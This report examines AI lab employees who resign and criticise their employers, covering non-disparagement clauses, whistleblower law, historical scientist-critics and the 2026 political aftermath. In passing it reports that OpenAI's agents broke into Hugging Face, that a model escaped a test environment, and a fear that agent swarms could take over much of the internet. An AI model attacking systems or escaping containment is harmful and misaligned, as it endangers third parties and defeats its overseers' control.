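At least one other lab had such clauses, although OpenAI's threat to cancel vested shares was unusually harsh. That summer Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He wrote that Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

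These events affect how much an outsider can infer when someone leaves without comment. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee's silence was almost worthless as evidence, because the company had made sure that speaking out could cost them a lot of money. Silence since then is somewhat better evidence that a person has no serious complaint, though they may still worry about confidentiality or their next job.

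### When giving up money makes a warning credible

Kokotajlo's refusal is some evidence that he meant what he said. The reasoning comes from the economics of signalling, which Michael Spence developed in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees. A costly act is informative if one kind of person would find it worth the cost and another kind would not. For a critic, the condition is:

gain to an insincere speaker < sum given up < the most a sincere speaker would pay

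Suppose an opportunist expects to make $400,000 from criticizing a lab, through speaking fees and a new job. A sincere critic would give up as much as $2 million to be free to warn people. If speaking out costs $50,000, both of them do it and the public can't tell them apart. If it costs $1.7 million, only the sincere critic speaks out, and at $3 million neither does.

People vary, so a real price never separates the sincere from the opportunists this neatly. Imagine 100 people with a complaint, of whom 20 are sincere and 80 are opportunists. If speaking is free, all of them speak, and 20% of the speakers are sincere. If speaking costs $1.7 million, perhaps ten sincere people and two opportunists still speak. Then 83% of the speakers are sincere, but half of the sincere people have kept quiet. The contract that made Kokotajlo believable may well have kept colleagues who agreed with him from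 speaking because they could not afford to.

The relevant loss is the one a person expected when they decided. Kokotajlo could not be sure that OpenAI would carry out its threat. If he thought the chance was even, his expected loss was about $850,000, still more than the opportunist in the example would pay. If he thought it was only one in ten, his expected loss was $170,000, and an opportunist might have taken the same gamble. He had good reason to take the threat seriously because it was in the company's documents.

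Giving up money is also much stronger evidence about a leaver's public warnings if they could have kept it by staying quiet. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, but he would have lost them even if he had left silently, or for a better-paid job that he expected to make up the difference. The loss suggests that he wasn't trying to maximise his pay at Anthropic, though it is much weaker evidence about his warnings.

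A sincere critic can still be wrong, and people have given up fortunes for mistaken causes. A sacrifice mainly helps rebut the suspicion that a critic is lying for profit, but many people who reject the labs' critics think those critics are wrong rather than dishonest.

Giving up the same sum also proves less when the person is rich. If $1.7 million was 85% of the Kokotajlos' wealth, they had about $2 million and would have been left with $300,000. For a researcher worth $50 million, the same loss would be 3.4% of their wealth. More researchers are that rich after Anthropic's stock-market listing, so giving up an amount that would have been striking in 2024 may not mean much now.

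An opportunist may also gain admiration, influence over legislation or a leading position in a movement by becoming a critic, and some people would happily pay $1.7 million for that. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project and became much better known than he had been at OpenAI. He could hardly have counted on this in April 2024, but an outsider can't measure how much he hoped for it. The calculation also leaves out the friends and future employers that sincere critics may lose.

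### What a company may keep secret

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo was one of them, and six signed anonymously. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let staff criticise them openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed.

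Companies have good reasons to resist that last request. A lab may have spent $100 million to learn that a training method works, and one sentence in a newspaper could give the result to every competitor. Technical details of how a model escaped from a test environment could help someone attack the same systems before the company repairs them. Safety staff may also read customers' conversations about their illnesses or suicidal thoughts, which those customers never agreed to make public. And an employee may think a channel has failed when the company considered the concern and disagreed.

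A less obvious harm is that if leaders expect their staff to publish internal debates, they will hold those debates in smaller groups, so fewer people will be able to object. Coxon said that people at OpenAI were already more guarded because they feared leaks.

None of this justifies a lifelong ban on disparagement. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects information, a non-disparagement agreement stops former employees from expressing opinions, such as that the company is careless, even when the facts behind them are already public. The best defence of such a clause is that a company that settles a dispute and pays severance shouldn't have to fund someone's campaign against it. That defence works when the company offers extra money for silence, but not when it threatens to take back pay the person has already earned.

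Confidentiality also makes critics harder to judge, because leavers may have to breach a contract to give outsiders proof. The records that could settle Jan Leike's complaint about computing power belong to OpenAI, and he couldn't simply publish them. Mrinank Sharma may have had no examples to support his criticism of Anthropic, or he may have withheld them to keep his promises to the company.

### Dangers that break no law

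Reporting a concern confidentially to the government could avoid much of this conflict, but whoever does so needs protection from retaliation. The letter's signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A factory worker who reports an illegal chemical discharge can name the rule the factory broke, but a researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe usually can't, because no statute sets a maximum permitted chance of catastrophe.

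The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has this gap too. It lets an American employee give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections, use the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. It is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and told a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. State laws generally focus on legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues single out New York's as the exception.

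| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most US state laws | Employees | A violation of the law | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks | A danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | AI companies' employees, plus contractors in the version proposed for the defence bill | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of the law | Proposed |
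| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees and contractors | A breach of EU law | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers | A breach of the law, or a danger to anyone's health or safety | In force since 1999 |

SB 53 goes further than most state laws because it lets employees report a danger that breaks no other rule. But the danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face might not have expected anything so severe. The law also prohibits large developers from breaking their own published safety frameworks, so a skipped test can be reportable even if it poses no catastrophic risk.

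SB 53 also covers few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Leike would probably have qualified at OpenAI, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have. He could still have used California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53.

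Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that already covers government employees, and it would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

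Binding AI safeguards stalled in the Senate in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That month ARI (2026), a campaign group, and its allies still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved Congress's attention, but did not include them in their minimum demands.

Even under a better standard, retaliation would be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53 eases the burden somewhat. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed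 to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But as far as the public knows, the executive's concerns were not about a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover complaints made to the press or on X, where most of the best-known critics have made theirs.

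The EU's rules are broader in this respect. Its Whistleblower Directive can protect people who go public if an earlier report brought no proper response in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Companies can't remove these rights by contract. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a danger that is lawful in the United States may be a breach in Europe. However, the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and a company could argue that this covers an escape during a test. An employee in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on the directive if a Californian employer dismissed them.

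In Britain, a worker can report a danger to anyone's health or safety without showing that it is illegal, and a contract term is void insofar as it forbids such a report. The worker usually has to tell the employer or a suitable regulator first, and the conditions for going to the press are strict. A DeepMind researcher in London therefore has fairly good legal protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, much more than a pretraining researcher in San Francisco has. However, the London researcher may have to wait a year to join a rival, while the one in San Francisco can do so immediately.

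## Earlier builders who became critics

Scientists objected to their own work, and sometimes left it, long before anyone founded a frontier lab. The best-documented cases come from the atomic bomb, wartime computing and earlier AI research. They are good evidence of how an objection forms and how colleagues react to it, because the people involved explained themselves in writing and their later careers are known. They can't show how often builders become critics, because historians mostly miss people who changed jobs without publishing their reasons.

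| Builder | What they worked on | Main objection | What they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat | The atomic bomb | Moral: the reason for building it had gone | The project, in 1944 |
| James Franck and Leo Szilard | The atomic bomb | Strategic and moral: using it on Japan without warning | Nothing, since they objected from inside |
| Norbert Wiener | Anti-aircraft control | Moral: the military would misuse his ideas | Military work, after 1945 |
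| Joseph Weizenbaum | ELIZA, a chatbot | Moral and intellectual | The mainstream of AI, though not his job |
| Terry Winograd | SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed English | Intellectual: the method could not lead to real understanding | That approach to AI |
| Joseph Redmon | YOLO, a system that finds objects in images | Moral: military and surveillance uses | Computer vision, for several years |

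### Rotblat's reason for leaving

Rotblat was a Polish physicist at the University of Liverpool. In 1944 he followed his mentor, James Chadwick, to Los Alamos to work on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb. He told the story in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the bomb project". In a passage quoted in the blog post *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled persuading himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He never imagined that they would drop it, even on the Germans.

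His reason for taking part therefore depended on Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the essay, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. The physicist Niels Bohr talked to Rotblat about the danger of an arms race after the war. It was also becoming clear that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, he asked to leave.

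Rotblat wrote this 40 years later and admitted that he might not have Groves's exact words. *Joseph Rotblat*, a profile, quotes him as saying that he had doubted from the beginning that his presence was justified, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. This fits Ebaugh's theory that doubts start well before a resignation, though decades of campaigning may have strengthened his memory of his doubts.

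Chadwick passed Rotblat's request to leave on to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick dossier. In it, agents accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The agents had added invented conversations with dates, which he could easily disprove, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. He still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. A box with all his notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

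Anyone relying on the official files would have classed Rotblat's departure as one for family reasons. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal *Science*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He is the only one known to have done so, but the rules that kept his reasons secret would also have applied to anyone else who left on moral grounds.

After leaving weapons work, Rotblat stayed in physics and spent the rest of his academic career on medical uses of radiation. He organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, and helped to start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

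Some lab researchers do their work for a similar reason, because they worry that a less careful rival might develop advanced AI first. Rotblat learned that his rival had given up, but a lab will probably always have some competitor to worry about, so a researcher who joined for this reason may never learn so clearly that it no longer applies.

### Why his colleagues stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and he wanted to know why they didn't leave when he did. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists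 on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

This is one man's impression of people he disagreed with. It is useful here because nobody at Los Alamos owned shares in the project. If curiosity, career worries and deference were enough to keep people there, the same motives would probably keep many researchers at AI labs even if the labs stopped granting shares. The comparison is weaker for the argument about saving lives, since a country at war can appeal to a duty that a company can't.

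### Objecting without leaving

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory stayed and tried to change the government's mind. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945), they proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before any decision to use it on Japan.

Most of their argument was strategic. Scientists abroad already knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome it, and eight or ten to draw level. After that, only an international agreement could keep American cities safe, and few countries would trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. If agreement was impossible, they argued, surprise use was an even worse idea, because it would start an arms race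 at once and the United States would gain from every year of delay.

Franck and colleagues expected readers to ask why scientists who had started the project were now reluctant to use the bomb. They answered that, like Rotblat, they had feared a German bomb. A military censor inked out their next sentence. The government's panel of scientific advisers, which included Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, rejected a demonstration and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

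Szilard, one of the seven, had helped persuade the government to start the project in 1939. His new petition made a different argument, which he described in a letter to colleagues on 4 July 1945 as resting on "purely moral considerations". He added that people blamed ordinary Germans for keeping silent about Nazi crimes, and he thought the project's scientists would have much less excuse for keeping silent.

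In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Harry Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard had originally wanted to rule out its use altogether but softened the wording over several drafts. Seventy people, including him, signed the final version at Chicago.

The petition had much less success elsewhere. Edward Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having given in. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, the petition spread quickly until military authorities stopped it as a security risk. Many workers couldn't have signed anyway, because Groves had restricted information so that they didn't know they were making a bomb.

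Groves also insisted that the petition go through official channels, which meant through him. He held it until August, when an assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

Somebody in the government kept lists of the signers that labelled each one "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, thinks officials used the lists for retaliation. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers continued weapons work after the war. Many couldn't get security clearance and others refused to do such work, so for some of them speaking out eventually led to leaving weapons work, willingly or not.

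By staying, Franck and Szilard kept some access to the people advising on the decision, while Rotblat, in Liverpool, had none. But Franck and Szilard's objections had to pass through officials who opposed them, and they couldn't appeal to the public without revealing the bomb. AI researchers are much freer to object publicly. The employees who asked the US government in July 2026 for ways to pace AI development could publish their petition instead of relying on officials to deliver it.

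### Wiener refuses a request

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. He later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, describes cybernetics as a by-product of the war.

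The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned Norbert Wiener against military research. *Wiener, Norbert*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that in autumn 1945 he wrote a letter to MIT's president saying he intended to leave science, because scientists had become the military's armourers and had lost control of their research. He may never have sent it. He kept his job but gave up military work.

Wiener's public protest began when a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written during the war. The Atlantic Monthly published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that scholars usually share information with anyone who seriously asks for it, but that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown this could have terrible consequences. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain,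 and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians without protecting Americans. He would therefore decide for himself who received his ideas. He conceded that this might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

Wiener also admitted that the company could get the paper from the government if it tried hard enough. His refusal was a formality, and mostly an act of what Hirschman called voice. It gave him a chance to raise the issue, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could think about what they would do.

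The magazine's editor introduced Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but thought most scientists were enjoying their new prestige and higher salaries. Neither the editor nor Fenwick had counted how many scientists shared Wiener's view. Fenwick also thought some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards than he did but better logic.

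Wiener took seriously the objection that other people would do the work instead. In a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he worried that if scientists like him suppressed the new technology, they would leave it to less scrupulous engineers. He published the book anyway and tried to explain to the public what automatic machines might do. The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* describes his decision to avoid both government and industry and to spend much of his time on public education.

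Wiener probably lost influence by giving up military work. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) cites the historian Ronald Kline's view that he would have won more acclaim if he had continued with it. He refused Defense Department grants and had to watch while other people developed cybernetics with military money. An AI researcher who won't work for a frontier lab is in a similar position, because the labs have most of the computing power.

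### Doubts about the method

Wiener expected the technology to work and feared how people would use it. Some AI researchers have instead decided that their field was making an intellectual mistake. Technical progress can refute their objection but not Wiener's.

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation. It looked for a keyword in what the user typed and applied a rule to the rest of the sentence. One rule, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, turned any sentence of the form "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah". With the right script, ELIZA sounded like a certain kind of psychotherapist, though it understood nothing.

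The University of St Andrews lecture slide *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists the reactions to ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum. People wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automating therapy, and some people believed it had solved language understanding. His secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

Weizenbaum's interpretation of that last episode changed. In a 1967 article, he cited it as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he used it to illustrate how much people's emotional involvement had startled him. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes the passage. He may have been uneasy from the start and left that unease out of a technical article. But an event that a critic later describes as a turning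 point may have seemed like a success at the time.

The book argued that human thought can't be reduced to logical rules, a theme examined in *The Limits of Computation*. It also made a moral claim, that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as a therapist's or a judge's, even if computers become able to do them. Today's AI models have made the first claim much harder to defend, at least as a prediction of what machines can do. The moral claim is more pressing than it was in 1976, because modern chatbots are far better than ELIZA at making people feel understood.

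Weizenbaum spent much of the rest of his life warning about computers. The IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum* records that by the 1970s he was outside the mainstream of AI, partly because he accused his colleagues of overselling their work and failing to keep their promises. He remained a professor at MIT.

Terry Winograd's case is closer to a pure intellectual disagreement. Around 1970, also at MIT, he built SHRDLU, a program that controlled a simulated world of coloured blocks. When a user typed an instruction to pick up a particular block, the program worked out which one they meant, moved anything in the way and could explain afterwards why it had done so. It worked because Winograd could describe everything in that small world with explicit facts and rules.

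Winograd came to believe that SHRDLU's method would never work for ordinary life. In Understanding Computers and Cognition (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, argued that people understand language against a background of shared experience, which nobody can write out in full. They wanted engineers to stop trying to imitate understanding and instead build tools that help people communicate. Language models have since learned to discuss almost any subject without anyone writing out that background. Their success shows that much of what Winograd had wanted was possible by another method, though it doesn't vindicate SHRDLU's.

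Winograd stayed at Stanford University and began researching how people use computers. Like Yann LeCun, who left Meta to work on world models, he backed his technical criticism by working on an alternative. He also had moral concerns, and helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which campaigned against relying on computers in nuclear defence. His criticism of SHRDLU's method did not depend on those concerns.

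Wiener, Weizenbaum and Winograd could criticise their field without resigning because they were university professors. Researchers at frontier labs don't have tenure, so some who would have become critics inside a university must leave their lab to speak freely, as Geoffrey Hinton felt he had to.

### Redmon leaves and comes back

Joseph Redmon was a graduate student at the University of Washington when he and his co-authors introduced YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a system for finding objects in images, in 2016. Earlier systems typically examined many parts of an image separately. YOLO processed the whole image in one pass, which made it fast enough for live video.

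His doubts were public well before he announced that he had stopped. According to the description of his 2018 talk, *Computers can see. Now what?*, he began to question the ethics of his research when the military took an interest in using computer vision for drone warfare. In *YOLOv3* (2018), a paper he wrote with his adviser, Ali Farhadi, he joked bitterly about what Google, Facebook and the military might do with such systems, and disclosed in a footnote that Google and the Office of Naval Research were funding him. He and Farhadi wrote that researchers should at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it.

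In February 2020, a leading AI conference began asking authors to describe the wider effects of their research. During an online argument about the new rule, Redmon wrote that he had given up computer vision because the military uses and privacy problems had become "impossible to ignore". Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports several replies. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist in Toronto, thought predicting social effects was a job for specialists, which Redmon considered a very bad argument. Kevin Zakka, a student at Stanford, suggested Redmon could have used his reputation to raise awareness instead of leaving. Others suggested he work only on medical images.

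Reports differ on how much he condemned. According to *Code No Evil*, he said computer vision had "almost no upside and enormous downside risk". Synced reports a similar remark about facial recognition alone. The narrower version fits better with what he did later.

He had probably stopped doing AI research long before he said so. His website lists no papers between 2018 and 2025, and in notes there for a talk called *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (2026), he dates his departure to the period after YOLOv3. By the time of the argument, he was working in his university's programming-languages laboratory. Any measurement of the effect of his departure that starts in February 2020 therefore starts perhaps two years late.

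Other researchers built on Redmon's published work and released *YOLOv4* (2020) two months after his announcement. It was about 10% more accurate than his last version and 12% faster, and they designed it so that anyone could train it on one ordinary graphics chip. Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) described it as a relief to many in the field. The review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) still called Redmon's YOLOv3 the most popular version.

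Redmon has since returned to computer vision with a different purpose, and now works at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which he and Farhadi co-wrote, describes a model trained on satellite images to help environmental and humanitarian groups with tasks such as conserving mangroves. Each pixel covers ten metres, so the images are far too coarse to show anyone's face. This avoids one of the harms that worried him, but the model is free to download and an army could presumably use it.

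### Counting the officials who resigned in protest

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck wanted to find out what usually happens to people who leave in protest. In Resignation in Protest (1975), they listed senior American officials who had resigned, with or without protest.

They looked at people who served between 1900 and 1970 as assistant secretaries or higher in federal departments, or in senior White House posts. They left out those who appeared to have resigned because of illness or age. According to Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, they counted a resignation as a protest if the person criticised the government in a "reasonably loud, clear" and attributable way from six months before leaving to two years after. They made a similar list for Britain. The counts below come from Martin Herz's review in the Foreign Service Journal (1975).

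| Country and type of resignation | Number | Later returned to an equal or higher full-time government post |
|---|---|---|
| United States, quiet | 355 | 73 (20.6%) |
| United States, public protest | 34 | 1 (3%) |
| Britain, quiet | 36 | 15 (41.7%) |
| Britain, public protest | 42 | 19 (45.2%) |

Fewer than one in ten of the Americans protested, compared with more than half of the British. Protest seems to have ended American careers in government without hurting British ones. Weisband and Franck concluded that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward for ethical autonomy" (quoted in Davis, 2017, *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*). Davis drew the practical lesson that American officials who disagree with a policy should resign quietly and give a bland excuse.

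The American gap is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the 34 protesters had returned at the quiet leavers' rate of 20.6%, about seven would have come back, and the chance of one or none would have been about four in a thousand. But Shapiro objects that the figures don't show why people stayed out of government. A protester may have been too disillusioned to want another post, or the other party may have won the next election. If half of the protesters had no wish to return, about three or four of the remaining 17 would have come back at the quiet leavers' rate, and the chance of one or none would have been about one in ten. This calculation favors Shapiro's objection, because some of the quiet leavers must have lost interest too.

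He also doubts that a quiet resignation shows a lack of principle. Thomas Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without publicly attacking him, then led an opposition party that eventually defeated the policies he disliked. Jefferson would count as silent by Weisband and Franck's definition. Staying can also be a considered choice. When Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the Watergate special prosecutor in 1973, two senior Justice Department officials left rather than obey. Robert Bork, next in line, carried out the order because he thought another resignation would cripple the department. He then kept the investigation going and appointed a new prosecutor.

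Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counts more than 100 protest resignations in Donald Trump's first administration, and CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* counts about 70 in the early part of his second. These tallies don't continue the 1975 figures because both include less senior people than the book did. Calculating a rate from either total would also require the number who left quietly.

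Herz offers one explanation for the difference between the two countries. A British minister who resigns usually keeps a seat in Parliament and can go on arguing there, while an American appointee typically has no elected office to return to. AI researchers have no such seat either, but unlike the American officials, they have a choice of employers. Jan Leike could criticise OpenAI and then do similar work at Anthropic, so the penalty for attacking one lab may be small. It is probably larger for someone who objects to the whole industry, as Jacob Coxon does.

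## Before-and-after evidence: what departures change

Comparing what happened before and after a public resignation from an AI lab is weak evidence of what the resignation changed, because other things usually change at the same time. In the summer before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's models hacked another company, and more than 1,100 lab employees asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. OpenAI also halted training of its latest models for two weeks that August, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anyone who credits Coxon with what followed has to show that these events wouldn't have caused it without him.

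### Why one post reached 100 million views

Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter drew about 1 million views in its first 48 hours in February 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's resignation post of May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and that Coxon's passed 100 million within days. By 13 September, paddo put Coxon's total at 169 million, about 28 times Leike's. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

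Better-known people had already given much the same warning, so Lichtenberg looks for what had changed in the audience. One of his explanations is that the public had turned against data centres, which house the chips that train and run AI models. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. People who were already angry with the industry may have been more willing to listen to someone who had just quit it.

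This probably helped, but opinion changed much less than the size of the audience. Lichtenberg dates the turn to February and March 2026, when opinion went from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Sharma resigned at almost exactly that time. Between his letter and Coxon's posts, opposition roughly doubled, while the audience grew more than a hundredfold. Worrying about an electricity bill is also very different from worrying about extinction.

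Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge a claim partly by how easily it comes to mind, which is easier when they hear it often. They then repeat it, so others hear it more often too, and the claim can come to seem well established without any new evidence. True claims can spread this way as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think he was right or wrong. Something as trivial as which accounts share a post first can decide whether a cascade starts.

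Repetition can also change a claim. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries about what happens when people repeat such a warning as a fixed date. Doubtful claims about Coxon spread too. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, suspects that false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic came from an inaccurate AI-written profile.

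paddo favours a third explanation, which is that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Earlier critics had mostly met with silence from inside their companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, called the response a preference cascade, in which people admit to a belief they had kept quiet about once they see others doing so. In that kind of cascade the belief exists before it spreads, whereas an availability cascade can create it. Evan Hubinger's reply came within hours, early enough to have boosted the post. But a post that is already popular also attracts more replies, and a single case can't show which came first.

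### What politicians did

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had fought to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

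Several of the proposals and company announcements that followed were already under way.

| What followed | When | Already under way before Coxon resigned? |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | September | Yes, Sanders was already drafting it |
| Ted Lieu's bill to require a "kill switch" that a person can operate | September | Probably, since he had a bill to promote within three days |
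| Ruben Gallego's proposal for a select committee on AI | September | Apparently not, though Lieu had privately pitched the same idea |
| Dario Amodei's call to slow down | 12 September | Partly, since he had signed the employees' letter in July |
| A voluntary White House accord with AI companies | By early October | Partly, since a voluntary review framework dated from August |
| Anthropic's draft AI bill | Leaked by October | Unclear, though the company had long supported compulsory risk assessments |
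| Amodei's five principles for legislation | November | Partly, since they build on his September plan |

The Straits Times reported on 9 September that Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill, but Solender wrote two days later that Sanders had promised to introduce it "soon". Either way, Coxon can't have been the reason they started work on it.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with a bigger achievement, reporting that Cruz was co-sponsoring a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and fellow Republican John Thune to let regulators block models that pose a catastrophic risk. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this, and Solender's account of the responses in Congress, published the day before, doesn't mention such a bill.

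The people who controlled the agenda did much less. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. President Trump dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). The week before Coxon's posts, he had also deflected questions about AI safety and stressed the need to stay ahead of China, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

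By early December none of these bills had become law. Coxon got members of Congress talking about proposals some of them already had, but there is no sign yet that he changed a vote. Many Democrats described AI as an issue to tackle in 2027, so it is too early to say whether their interest will last.

### Amodei's response

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a call to slow AI development four days after Coxon resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons other than the resignation for changing his mind, although the timing makes the essay look like a reply. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. The title also echoes the employees'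 letter of July, which he linked to.

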